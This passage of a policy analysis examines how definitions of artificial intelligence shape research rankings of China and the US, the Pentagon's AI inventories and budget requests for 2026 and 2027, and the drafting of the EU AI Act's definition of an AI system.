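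The definition of AI is one reason the counts differ. Cady and Etzioni counted every paper that Microsoft Academic Graph filed under "artificial intelligence", and only 29% of the papers appeared in both their count and CSET's. Murdick and colleagues mention two other possible reasons, which are unrelated to the definition of AI.

The teams assigned papers to countries differently. Cady and Etzioni treated an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or the name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven listed names, mostly of cities. They admit that this rule counts Alibaba as American. Read literally, the rule also leaves out American non-profits with .org addresses, including the Allen Institute itself. CSET used recorded locations, and the two methods gave different countries for 10% of the articles.

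The two studies may also have handled ties differently. If a year's top 1% has room for 1,000 papers, and 980 papers have more than 50 citations while another 60 have exactly 50, a program that stops at 1,000 must pick 20 of the 60 arbitrarily. Murdick and colleagues kept all the tied papers, while Cady and Etzioni did not say what they did. Keeping ties makes the cut-off slightly looser. Murdick and colleagues note that looser cut-offs generally raise China's share, so their rule probably moved the crossing earlier. They also used each paper's highest citation count across three databases, while Cady and Etzioni used one database.

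Nobody has worked out how much each choice contributes to the seven-year gap between 2018 and 2025. Murdick and colleagues found that switching databases while keeping their own definition of AI moved the crossing years by one to three years. It would be wrong to cite the gap as the effect of defining AI differently, although the title of their paper suggests that reading.

In a later brief, CSET looked at the top 5% of AI papers rather than the top 1%, and put China level with the United States in 2019. As a rule of thumb, a looser cut-off puts China level earlier, so this should have happened before 2018. Something else in the procedure must have changed the result. In the same brief, CSET also counted papers at 13 leading AI conferences in 2019, where the American share was 51% and China's was 31%.

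### Vision, robotics and language

When Murdick and colleagues divided AI into subfields, they kept the method the same, so the differences between subfields are differences in the research and not in the counting. These are the years in which China's share of the top 1% of papers passed those of its rivals:

| Field | Passed the European Union | Passed the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
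| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

Computer vision is the interpretation of images, and natural language processing is the work on text that led to today's chatbots. An official who looked only at the row for all AI in 2020 would have concluded that the United States had lost its lead and missed that it still led in natural language processing.

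The overall figure also depends on how much people publish in each subfield. According to *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, vision made up 32% of AI articles between 2017 and 2022, robotics 15% and language 11%. A country that is strong in vision will therefore do well in a ranking of "AI", however it does in language. The word is so general that a single number covers fields in which countries rank differently.

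### The rankings of 2025 and 2026

Newer rankings have better data but still disagree by large factors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found about 258,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024. It counts English-language computer science papers, which an automatic classifier sorts by topic. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), which uses the company's own database, gives 60,000 for the same year. A Chinese white paper gives 273,900 for China alone, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*.

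The Chinese and Stanford figures probably differ because they define AI differently. The white paper concentrates on "AI for science", the use of AI in other disciplines, while Stanford HAI limits its count to computer science. A paper that uses a protein-structure predictor to study an enzyme may therefore count as AI in the white paper but not in Stanford HAI's figures. Missing information about authors' countries cannot explain the difference. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the world's AI papers to China and 7.3% to the United States, and has no country for 39.3%. Even if all the papers without a country were Chinese, China would have about 147,000, little more than half of the white paper's total.

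Other counts use narrower definitions. *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) counts scientific papers that use a foundation model, a large model that people adapt to many purposes. It identifies these papers by having language models check for actual use instead of relying on keywords. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, ranks countries in "advanced data analytics" and gives China 33.2% of the field's highly cited papers from 2019 to 2023. Computer Weekly reported that figure under the headline *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research*.

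China publishes more AI papers than the United States, according to every source here that compares their totals. Which country leads in influential papers depends on how highly cited a paper must be to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits China with 33% of the most-cited tenth of AI papers from 2019 to 2024 and the United States with 24%. Stanford HAI finds American authors on 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and Chinese authors on 41.

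The Observatory had reported the opposite order for 2017 to 2022, with the United States at 36% and China at 31%. Part of that reversal is probably real, as the newer period includes two more years of Chinese growth. But *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that the Observatory had also corrected millions of records of where authors work, which lowered some countries' totals. A reader who compares the two releases cannot separate the growth from the corrections. The *Documentation* for the Observatory's Research Almanac also warns against using the figures alone to decide which country is "ahead". The data leave out papers published only in Chinese and research that companies and armies do not publish.

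Which country leads in AI patents depends on whether one counts patents or citations. By Stanford HAI's count, China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, but American patents attracted 52% of all citations that AI patents received between 2010 and 2024. Definitions of an AI patent also vary. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compares four ways of identifying them among American patents: keywords, citations of scientific papers, and the classification schemes of the World Intellectual Property Organization and the US patent office. CSET's tracker assigns a patent to the country where it is filed, as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) explains, so a German company that files in China adds to China's total.

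The United States attracts far more private AI investment than China, with $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* notes that Chinese governments also invest through state-backed "guidance funds", which complicate the comparison. These totals also depend on which companies a database classifies as AI, and the MMC Ventures study of European startups suggests that such classifications can be generous.

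Public spending shows most clearly how a counting rule can create a lead. Stanford HAI estimates that from 2013 to 2024 the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI, and the European countries it tracked committed about $3.7 billion. The US total is more than five times larger mainly because it includes $15.9 billion in grants, mostly for research, while the European total includes none, because Europe has no systematic records of them. Contracts alone come to $3.9 billion in the US and $3.7 billion in Europe. Even these figures aren't directly comparable, since European records often give the maximum value of an agreement instead of the amount spent. Stanford HAI presents the two regions separately for these reasons, and the comparison does not include China.

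### From a ranking to a budget

If rankings influence public money, we should be able to trace one from publication to a decision. The Allen Institute's forecast is the easiest to trace because it gave a date that people could repeat. The Express Tribune's *China is overtaking US in artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that the forecast came with a call for Washington to develop a national AI strategy. In MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research*, Etzioni said that America's economy and security had benefited greatly from research done at home. In 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative used the forecast as background when it asked people to predict the ratio of Chinese to American papers in the top 1%. The answers were to serve as one indicator in a study of relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

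The link between these counts and budgets or national strategies is unproven. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, a month before the forecast appeared, so the order cannot have depended on it. Murdick and colleagues show that definitions change the results of analyses and expect this to affect policy, but they do not name a decision that a different definition would have changed. Officials speak of a race with China when they ask for defence money or faster approval of data centres, but they can do so without relying on any particular count.

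Without a decision to examine, the test cannot show which technology got the money. We can still ask what difference the counting rule could have made. A congressional committee that accepted 2018 as the date China took the lead would have believed China was already ahead, and one that accepted 2025 would have believed it soon would be. Either belief is a good argument for spending more. Narrowing "AI" to language research would have changed the message much more, since the United States still led there in 2019, although a committee can also vote money to protect a lead.

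## How the Pentagon defines, counts and buys AI

American law first defined artificial intelligence in August 2018, in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, one of the yearly laws that set defence policy. Since then the Pentagon has tried to count its AI projects and staff, and its requests to Congress under the heading of AI have grown from under $1 billion for 2022 to tens of billions for 2027. No one could trace a decision to the research rankings, but defence budget lines show what the money was meant to buy.

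### Five definitions in one

Section 238(g) lists five kinds of thing that count as AI, and a system needs to fit only one of them. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) reprint the text in *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, a handbook for legislators from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. Each limb could let in software that few engineers would call AI:

1. A system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that learns from data and improves. An aircraft's automatic landing system copes with gusts that nobody can predict. The part about learning could admit a spreadsheet that refits a trend line whenever somebody adds a month of figures.
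2. A system, in software, hardware or any other form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action. A program that plans delivery routes would qualify, and so perhaps would a factory arm that repeats a single weld.
3. A system designed to think or act like a person, with neural networks given as an example. The designers of an automated phone line with scripted answers meant it to act like a receptionist.
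4. A set of techniques, such as machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task. The rule-based benefit calculator approximates what a caseworker does.
5. A system designed to act rationally, such as a robot or software agent that perceives, plans and acts to reach a goal. A stockroom program that reorders parts whenever that is cheaper than running out is rational in the economist's sense.

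Some of these readings stretch the words, and courts have hardly interpreted the section, so it is unclear how far a judge would accept them. But the landing system, which Lighthill cited as ordinary engineering, is a real problem for the definition. Under section 238(g) it is AI unless a pilot watching the instruments counts as "significant" oversight, a term the section does not define.

A system that fits none of the definition's five parts may still count as AI, because the section states only that AI "includes" them. The drafters also included both acting like a person and acting rationally, which are on opposite sides of the Russell and Norvig typology that Krafft and colleagues used to sort definitions.

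The section is very general as well as vague, since it covers both a targeting system and a program that matches invoices.

### Why the breadth suited the Pentagon

Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on section 238(g), thinks the definition's breadth had sensible purposes. The department includes the armed services, separate agencies and a large network of contractors, which need a shared vocabulary to plan, budget for, buy and maintain anything together. The definition also supported the creation of a senior post in charge of AI across the department. Under a narrow definition, a service could have kept a project away from that official by arguing that its technique didn't count as AI. A broad definition is also less likely to go out of date. Dalton doubts whether LLMs fit the definition comfortably, since it predates them, but they probably do, because a chatbot solves tasks that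 call for communication.

A wide definition also helps with funding, because officials can legitimately present a wide range of programmes as AI investments. The section was written when defence officials were worried about China's state-backed AI programme, and Dalton argues that it justifies billions of dollars of research and purchases by treating AI as strategically important. The wide definition also makes AI washing easy. Dalton is most critical of the part on techniques that approximate a cognitive task, which could arguably cover recommendation algorithms, basic statistical models or rule-based systems.

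Dalton's examples of AI washing are streaming services and smart appliances, though, and the entry names no defence programme that won money by changing its label. Dalton therefore shows that there is an opportunity and a motive for relabelling defence programmes, but not that it has happened. Checking would require a list of the Pentagon's AI projects with the technique and cost of each.

### Counting the projects

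In December 2020 Congress told the Pentagon to compile an inventory of its AI projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the first results in *Status of Developing and Acquiring Capabilities for Weapon Systems* (2022). As of April 2021 the Pentagon had identified 685 projects. The Army had 232, the Navy 215, the Air Force and Space Force together 80, the Marine Corps 33, and the rest of the department 125. Research and development accounts paid for 602 of the projects and procurement accounts for only 83, so most were still in development.

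The inventory left out classified projects and anything paid for from operations and maintenance, the account for the daily running of the forces. The department had searched its budget documents by computer, and the documents for these two kinds of spending were not machine-readable, so the omissions had nothing to do with the meaning of "AI". Officials expected to find more projects in the operations account but couldn't estimate how many.

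The inventory also gave no costs. The budget documents often did not describe what the AI in a project did, or how much of the project's cost went on it. If the Navy buys a ship with a program for predicting engine faults, documents like these cannot show whether AI accounts for a thousandth of the price or a tenth. GAO concluded that the department could not identify its overall funding for AI. On this evidence, Dalton's claim that section 238(g) enabled the systematic tracking of AI spending was at best premature, at least up to 2022.

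Even within GAO's report, the meaning of AI shifted. Its summary distinguishes AI, which learns, from traditional software, which follows fixed instructions. But it then names "expert knowledge" as the oldest type of AI. Its example is aircraft maintenance software that diagnoses faults by applying rules written by maintenance professionals, which would make it traditional software under that distinction. Officials in the Pentagon's research office told GAO that the department had no deep-learning neural networks in use. If they were right, none of the AI the Pentagon was then using relied on the technique behind today's chatbots.

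The department's 2018 AI strategy used another definition, the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. In a companion report, *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022), GAO recommended a common terminology and a proper plan for the inventory. The department issued a terminology memo in September 2023, adopted a federal glossary, and sent the White House budget office a roadmap for capturing its AI investments. GAO has since closed both recommendations as implemented. That does not mean that anyone has produced a reliable total, because the roadmap only sets out how to count the investments.

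### Counting the people

In *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023), GAO found that the Pentagon also could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department had described AI work roles and identified some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for the remaining steps, such as entering the new roles in its personnel databases.

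The problem had not been fixed when GAO last reported on it, in September 2025. Two of GAO's three recommendations were still open and the third was partly addressed. The department had promised to code the AI roles by September 2026 and finish the work by the end of March 2027, but had not updated GAO since August 2024. Two years after the memo on common terminology, its plans still used labels such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", which also cover people who are not AI specialists.

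Chatbots have since made it harder to decide who counts as an AI worker. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators in May 2026 that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Counting everyone who uses AI at work would now include about half the department, while counting only those who can build it would include a tiny fraction of that number.

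### The 2026 request

GAO recorded a Pentagon request of $874 million to support AI directly in the 2022 fiscal year. News reports put the 2026 request at $13.4 billion, about fifteen times as much, but that figure covered "AI and autonomy". In defence, autonomy means a machine's ability to act without further human input, whether or not it has learned anything from data. The reports said $9.4 billion of the 2026 request was for aerial drones.

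That is 70% of the total, which leaves $4.0 billion for everything else. Software's share must be smaller than that, because the $4.0 billion also covers machines that travel on land and under water. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* lists programmes from that year's request that give a rough idea of software's share. The Army wanted $486 million for basic AI research and development, and the department wanted $582 million for Alpha-1, a scheme to supply all the services with data labelling and tools for putting models into use. Together these requests come to about $1.1 billion, or 8% of $13.4 billion, though the article does not show whether they were counted in that total.

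Most of the larger items on Defense One's list are vehicles. They include $789 million for the Air Force's "wingman" aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and $185 million for large undersea drones. The list also includes drones that are hardly autonomous, with $29 million to modernise the MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew flies from the ground, and $361 million to update the MQ-4C Triton, which watches the sea from high altitude. Most of the $13.4 billion was not for artificial intelligence in the everyday sense.

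This request is also hard to compare with what Congress enacted, because Congress votes money for accounts and programmes rather than for a heading like "AI and autonomy". It also often departs from what the Pentagon asks for. The Army, for instance, requested $2.48 billion for science and technology in 2026 and received over $4 billion.

### Adding up the 2027 request

For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for so much under several overlapping headings that the published figures seem to contradict one another. Three documents resolve most of the confusion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) itemises the largest sums. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) covers the whole request, and the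 Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) compares what the Pentagon asked for with what Congress has done. The main figures fit together like this:

| Requested | Heading | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| $102.5 billion | Next Generation Technology and Autonomy | $53.6 billion for drones, $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for AI "pace setting projects" |
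| $54.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | The same $53.6 billion for drones, plus $1.0 billion of ordinary funding |
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | The same $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, plus $12.5 billion for other AI and command systems |
| $46.0 billion | Sovereign AI Infrastructure, also called the sovereign AI Arsenal | Chips, computing centres and portable computing units |
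| $29.5 billion | AI Arsenal | Probably part of the $46.0 billion |

Without the overlaps, the five figures total between $113 billion and $116 billion, depending on whether the $58.5 billion also includes the deterrence money and the pace-setting projects. Simply adding them gives $291 billion.

The two figures for the AI Arsenal are the hardest to reconcile. DefenseScoop reported $29.5 billion for supercomputers and secure data centres, and the Congressional Research Service gives the same sum, but the Department of War's own total for sovereign AI is $46 billion. The research service's tables cover procurement and research but not operations or construction, so some of the $16.5 billion difference may be in those accounts. Some may also be listed under a different programme name. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a $4.2 billion procurement line called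 Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026. If that line is separate from the $29.5 billion, $12.3 billion remains unexplained.

The drone money, which the department calls "Drone Dominance", has five parts. The largest is $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea. Another $14.4 billion is for defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites. "Contested logistics", which means keeping forces supplied while under attack, gets $13.5 billion. That would pay for leased sites, commercial transport and thousands of container platforms, which are not themselves autonomous systems. People, exercises and sustainment take $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8%, is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that would let many drones work together.

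Software is a small part of the AI money as well. The overview book's $58.5 billion includes $6.8 billion to build AI into platforms and workflows, $2.2 billion for AI research, and $2.3 billion for two systems that help commanders share information and choose targets across the services. These total $11.3 billion, or 19%, compared with 79% for the AI Arsenal. The closest match to the 2026 "AI and autonomy" total is probably this $58.5 billion plus the $54.0 billion the book gives for autonomous and remotely operated systems. On a generous count, software and research make up 14% of that combined amount, compared with at most 30% in 2026.

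The Department of War also labels the same sums differently in different places. The summary chapter of its overview book lists $58.5 billion for "AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control", the effort to link the services' sensors and commanders, while a later chapter lists the same $58.5 billion for AI alone. The difference in dollars is small, since the book attributes only $2.3 billion to command and control. The department's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", but the overview book lists the same sum for defences against drones, $14.4 billion of which is already counted under Drone Dominance. The slides' total of "over $74 billion" for drones and counter-drone work is still about right, since the overview book's figures add up to $74.6 billion with nothing counted twice.

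### What Congress had agreed to

The Pentagon requested nearly all of this money outside the normal defence bills. "Discretionary" spending goes through yearly authorisation and appropriations acts, but the whole $102.5 billion was "mandatory" money, which the Pentagon assumed Congress would provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon's acting budget chief, Jules Hurst, said it had used mandatory funding for one-time increases and to have more freedom over when to commit the money. Some members of Congress objected. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials he would put priority needs in the base budget or in a supplemental request.

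By 3 September 2026, Congress had passed neither of the two regular defence bills for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House had passed its version of the authorisation bill, and committees had approved a Senate version and a House appropriations bill. All three bills included the $1.0 billion of ordinary funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, less than 2% of the $54.6 billion requested for it. The Senate bill would also restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws. The research service's table showed nothing enacted for the group or for the AI Arsenal.

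The growth also looks steeper than it is. At the May hearing, which she chaired, Senator Joni Ernst described the group's budget as rising from $225 million to about $55 billion, a more than 240-fold increase. But the Department of War describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, so the comparison is between one year's funding and several years' funding.

### The nuclear comparison

The hearing took place on 19 May 2026, before the Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats. Elissa Slotkin, its senior Democrat, said that the public should understand AI as a race like the nuclear race, and that "who gets to the most capable AI first does really matter". She said China was 6 to 12 months behind and that the United States would need people, chips and power to win.

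This argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. When Slotkin asked Michael what would happen if China won, the dangers Michael described also came from these models rather than from small drones. Michael said that China was cheaply copying American models and removing their safeguards, so the copies might help to make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Michael also expected AI to help design better weapons, through physics and materials science, and to make Chinese spying more intrusive.

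At this hearing, the senators did not directly use this argument to support the drone money. When Michael described the two large requests, for computing power and for autonomous warfare, he justified the second by saying the country had to prepare for the next war instead of the last one. The other reasons given for drones and drone defences came from recent fighting. Ernst pointed to Ukraine, where new ideas reach the battlefield very quickly, and to the LUCAS drone's first use in combat, against Iran. The Department of War likewise cites the lessons of recent conflicts to justify buying small drones in bulk.

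Slotkin later returned to the nuclear comparison to argue for regulation. The government had paid for the atomic bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI. Congress had set limits on nuclear technology, and Slotkin wanted it to do the same for AI. Slotkin also criticised the decision to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In this hearing, at least, the comparison supported the case for oversight and export controls more than the case for weapons budgets.

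Ernst loosely connected the work of frontier laboratories with autonomous systems by introducing both as parts of "the topic of AI", and said the whole committee supported the department's direction in "AI and autonomous warfare". A senator who had just heard about a nuclear-style race would have had little reason to separate the two. But one hearing isn't enough to show that anyone voted for drones because of an argument about language models, and Congress has voted on very little of the money.

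### Rules for AI and rules for weapons

The Pentagon also regulates itself, in two quite different ways. The first is a set of five ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, which require everything called AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. GAO attributes them to the risk to human life, and an official gave it the example of a precision-strike model that fails and hits a civilian. But the principles also apply to AI outside combat, which GAO says could include programs that resolve unmatched financial transactions, predict maintenance needs or review health screenings.

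So a danger seen in weapons became a reason for rules about accounting software. In this case, this does little harm, because the principles are broad enough to be easy to follow. Some even suit office programs better than weapons, such as equity, which matters greatly when a model helps vet people for security clearances. But the principles would suit office programs badly if each one required the testing that a missile needs.

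The other approach is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The definition does not depend on the technique, so it covers a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles even if the gun follows handwritten rules. A drone whose neural network points out vehicles to a human pilot is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot decides what to attack, although it is AI under section 238(g).

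Because of this, disputes about what counts as AI cannot change whether the directive covers a particular weapon or chatbot. Drafters can still disagree about borderline cases, such as an operator who approves a group of targets in advance. At the hearing, Ernst suggested that the directive was not designed for the pace at which the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions, and Michael agreed that it needed updating. The category is also broad. Michael's examples ranged from machines that find and destroy mines to interceptors in space that would hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. A mine-clearing machine's mistake might waste a charge on a rock, while an interceptor's could bring down a civilian rocket. Michael wanted policy to allow for different levels of risk, which means dividing the category by target and consequence.

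Slotkin's own bill on military AI takes the same approach. Slotkin says it would keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions, require a human decision to launch nuclear weapons, and rule out domestic surveillance. Because each of these limits concerns an act, it would work much the same way under a much narrower or wider definition of AI.

### Whether the word moved the money

For most of the drone money, the first two questions of the test have the same answer. People cited the benefits of cheap drones in Ukraine and Iran, and the Pentagon wants to buy cheap drones and defences against them. That argument doesn't depend on the word "AI". The evidence supports the logistics network less directly, since what makes drones useful in one war does not show that thousands of containers are the best way to supply them in another. But that is a question about warfare, which a clearer definition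 of AI would not settle.

Someone who used the frontier-model race to argue for drones could say that drones use AI too, which is partly right. A drone with a neural network trained to recognise vehicles in camera images can keep following one after jamming cuts the link to its pilot, and GAO lists computer vision and robotic autonomy among the uses of machine learning. Michael thought Google's large video collection might give it an advantage in robotics and therefore in autonomous weapons. He also complained that Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for managing battles and directing interceptions, so the Pentagon clearly hopes to use frontier models close to combat.

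The nuclear comparison depends on more than a shared method, however. It holds only if whoever first has the most capable general model gains an advantage that the other side cannot easily make up. The network that recognises a vehicle is a predictive model, usually small enough to run on the drone, and a country could be a year behind in language models and still make very good recognition networks. Most Drone Dominance money goes to vehicles, defences and supply, where the number a country can build matters more than how intelligent each one is. The technical link is strongest for the $4.5 billion of software for collaborative autonomy, which would let commanders state an aim and leave the drones to work out the details, and language models might help a good deal with that.

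A narrower word than "AI" would probably have made little difference to the drone request, though it would have made the headlines about it more accurate. The Pentagon already used narrower terms. It gave the drones their own name, organisation and budget line, and the overview book lists autonomous systems separately from AI. Calling research "autonomy" did not always protect its funding either. At the same hearing, the Army and the Air Force both listed autonomy among the research areas where they had "taken risk", which is Pentagon language for accepting less money than they might have wanted. The Army expected commercial investment to fill the gap. If calling something AI or autonomy were enough to win funds, these small research budgets would have been the easiest to raise.

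The effect of the definition in Section 238(g) is harder to judge. A tighter definition would have produced a different inventory and perhaps a smaller remit for the official in charge of AI. Whether any project would have lost funding depends on programmes at the edge of the definition, such as rule-based maintenance software. The department could not say how much it was spending on the AI in each project, so the inventory lacked the cost data needed to detect AI washing.

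The AI Arsenal comes closest to what Slotkin and Michael were arguing about, since frontier models need very large numbers of chips. The department's stated reasons are more practical. It argues that buying separate clusters of processors as needs arise is inefficient, and that government-owned computing would remove duplication and increase its buying power. The same argument would work just as well for a programme called "supercomputers". The name may matter more for the size of the request, because a race to be first justifies spending $46 billion far better than avoiding duplication does.

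## How the European Union settled its legal definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on private companies as well as public bodies, so people argued more over its definition of AI than over the Pentagon's. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as judging people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour and then treating them badly for it. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include choosing between job applicants, credit scoring and policing. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

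Most other AI systems face hardly any requirements. The high-risk duties do not apply to a program that does not count as an AI system, whatever people use it for. The definition therefore matters most for borderline cases of AI whose use is on the high-risk list, such as the simple formulas that many banks use to score loan applicants.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament each adopted their own version before negotiating a final text, and the definition changed at every stage.

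### A definition with a list attached

The Commission's proposal covered "software" that used at least one technique listed in an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could have added similar techniques later without proposing a new law.

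The mixed group was broad enough to cover the search method used to defeat Kasparov at chess in 1997. It arguably also covered a shopkeeper's spreadsheet that forecasts next week's sales by averaging the last four weeks, because averaging is a statistical method and a forecast is a prediction. The spreadsheet would not have been subject to any serious requirements, since forecasting sales isn't a high-risk use, but an equally simple program that screened benefit claims would have been subject to many.

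In comments collected with those of Hungary and France in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland worried that the definition could capture "ordinary automated processes" with no AI in them, and suggested treating trained models as fundamental to AI. Italy's comments, in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), objected that the word "software" was too narrow because it leaves out AI built purely in hardware.

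### What the governments cut

Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's meetings, used written comments from eighteen governments to draft a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft counted a system as AI only if it worked out how to reach its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Slovenia explained that this would help exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI. The draft would probably have excluded the shopkeeper's average. It would still have covered logistic regression, the usual formula for scoring credit, because fitting a logistic regression is modelling and statistical methods were still on the list.

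The same draft, written a year before ChatGPT was released, added the word "infer" to the explanatory text and named "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images.

The position the Council agreed in December 2022 removed the mixed group, which had included "statistical approaches". It left only "machine learning and/or logic and knowledge based approaches" and required "elements of autonomy", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). This removed the most obvious basis for classifying the chess program as an AI system. The effect on logistic regression was harder to predict. Statisticians and machine learning engineers both regard it as one of their basic tools, so the change excludes it only if it doesn't count as machine learning.

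The Council's text also replaced the Commission's phrase "human-defined objectives" with "objectives". The governments' ambassadors approved that text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why "human-defined" disappeared

Parliament adopted its version in June 2023 and dropped the list of techniques. It borrowed instead from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had adopted in May 2019 as part of its AI principles. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's work.

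The 2019 version described a "machine-based system" that pursues "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding things, and whose outputs affect "real or virtual environments". "Machine-based" covers hardware, as Italy had wanted, and the definition mentions no technique. Parliament kept most of this but replaced the human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives".

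The OECD made the same replacement in November 2023. It explained that a developer may program an objective directly, but that a system may also have objectives nobody spelled out. A self-driving car may follow traffic rules without any representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly by training on people's judgments of its answers.

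The old wording, "human-defined objectives", probably covered ChatGPT anyway. People chose to train it to predict text and then to give answers that raters preferred, which could naturally be described as human-defined objectives. But a developer could have argued that nobody had defined the goals its model picked up in training. Dropping "human-defined" removed that defence without obviously extending the definition to systems it had previously excluded.

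At the same time, the OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it considers content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, and added that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

According to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*, the OECD revised its text with the AI Act in mind. The OECD says it wanted its definition to match the rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. The EU and the OECD may have borrowed from each other. The Council's drafts had used "infer" since 2021, and Parliament had written "explicit or implicit" five months before the OECD's members approved it, but similar wording alone is not enough to establish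 who copied whom.

### The final wording

Article 3(1) of the Act, the definition that became law in 2024, closely follows the revised OECD text. It restores "content" as a type of output, which the Commission's proposal had included and Parliament had left out. It adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may keep learning while in use. Because of the word "may", this clause does not change which systems the definition covers.

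The EU also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" in the Act's definition. The OECD had just rewritten similar wording because readers could take it to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time, rather than that some systems have more autonomy than others.

The techniques still appear in recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not impose duties. It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable a system to infer, but does not mention statistics. The recital also excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which seems to describe the rule-based benefit calculator. But an expert system also runs on rules that people wrote, and the recital's phrase "encoded knowledge" seems to include it. The legislators evidently expected the Act to cover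 some systems that do not learn from data, because Article 10 has a separate provision for high-risk AI systems developed without training a model.

Because the final Act dropped the annex, the Commission cannot update a binding list of techniques. It writes non-binding guidelines instead, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### How much depends on "infers"

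The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its guidelines a few days later and formally adopted them that July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines split Article 3(1) into seven elements: a system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt, has objectives, infers how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or content, and can influence its surroundings.

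Most of these elements exclude very little. All software is machine-based. A system can count as autonomous even if a person types in the inputs, as long as nobody specified its output exactly. Adaptiveness is optional, and objectives may be implicit. A payroll program would arguably meet all these criteria. The Commission therefore calls the capacity to infer the "key, indispensable condition" that separates AI from other software.

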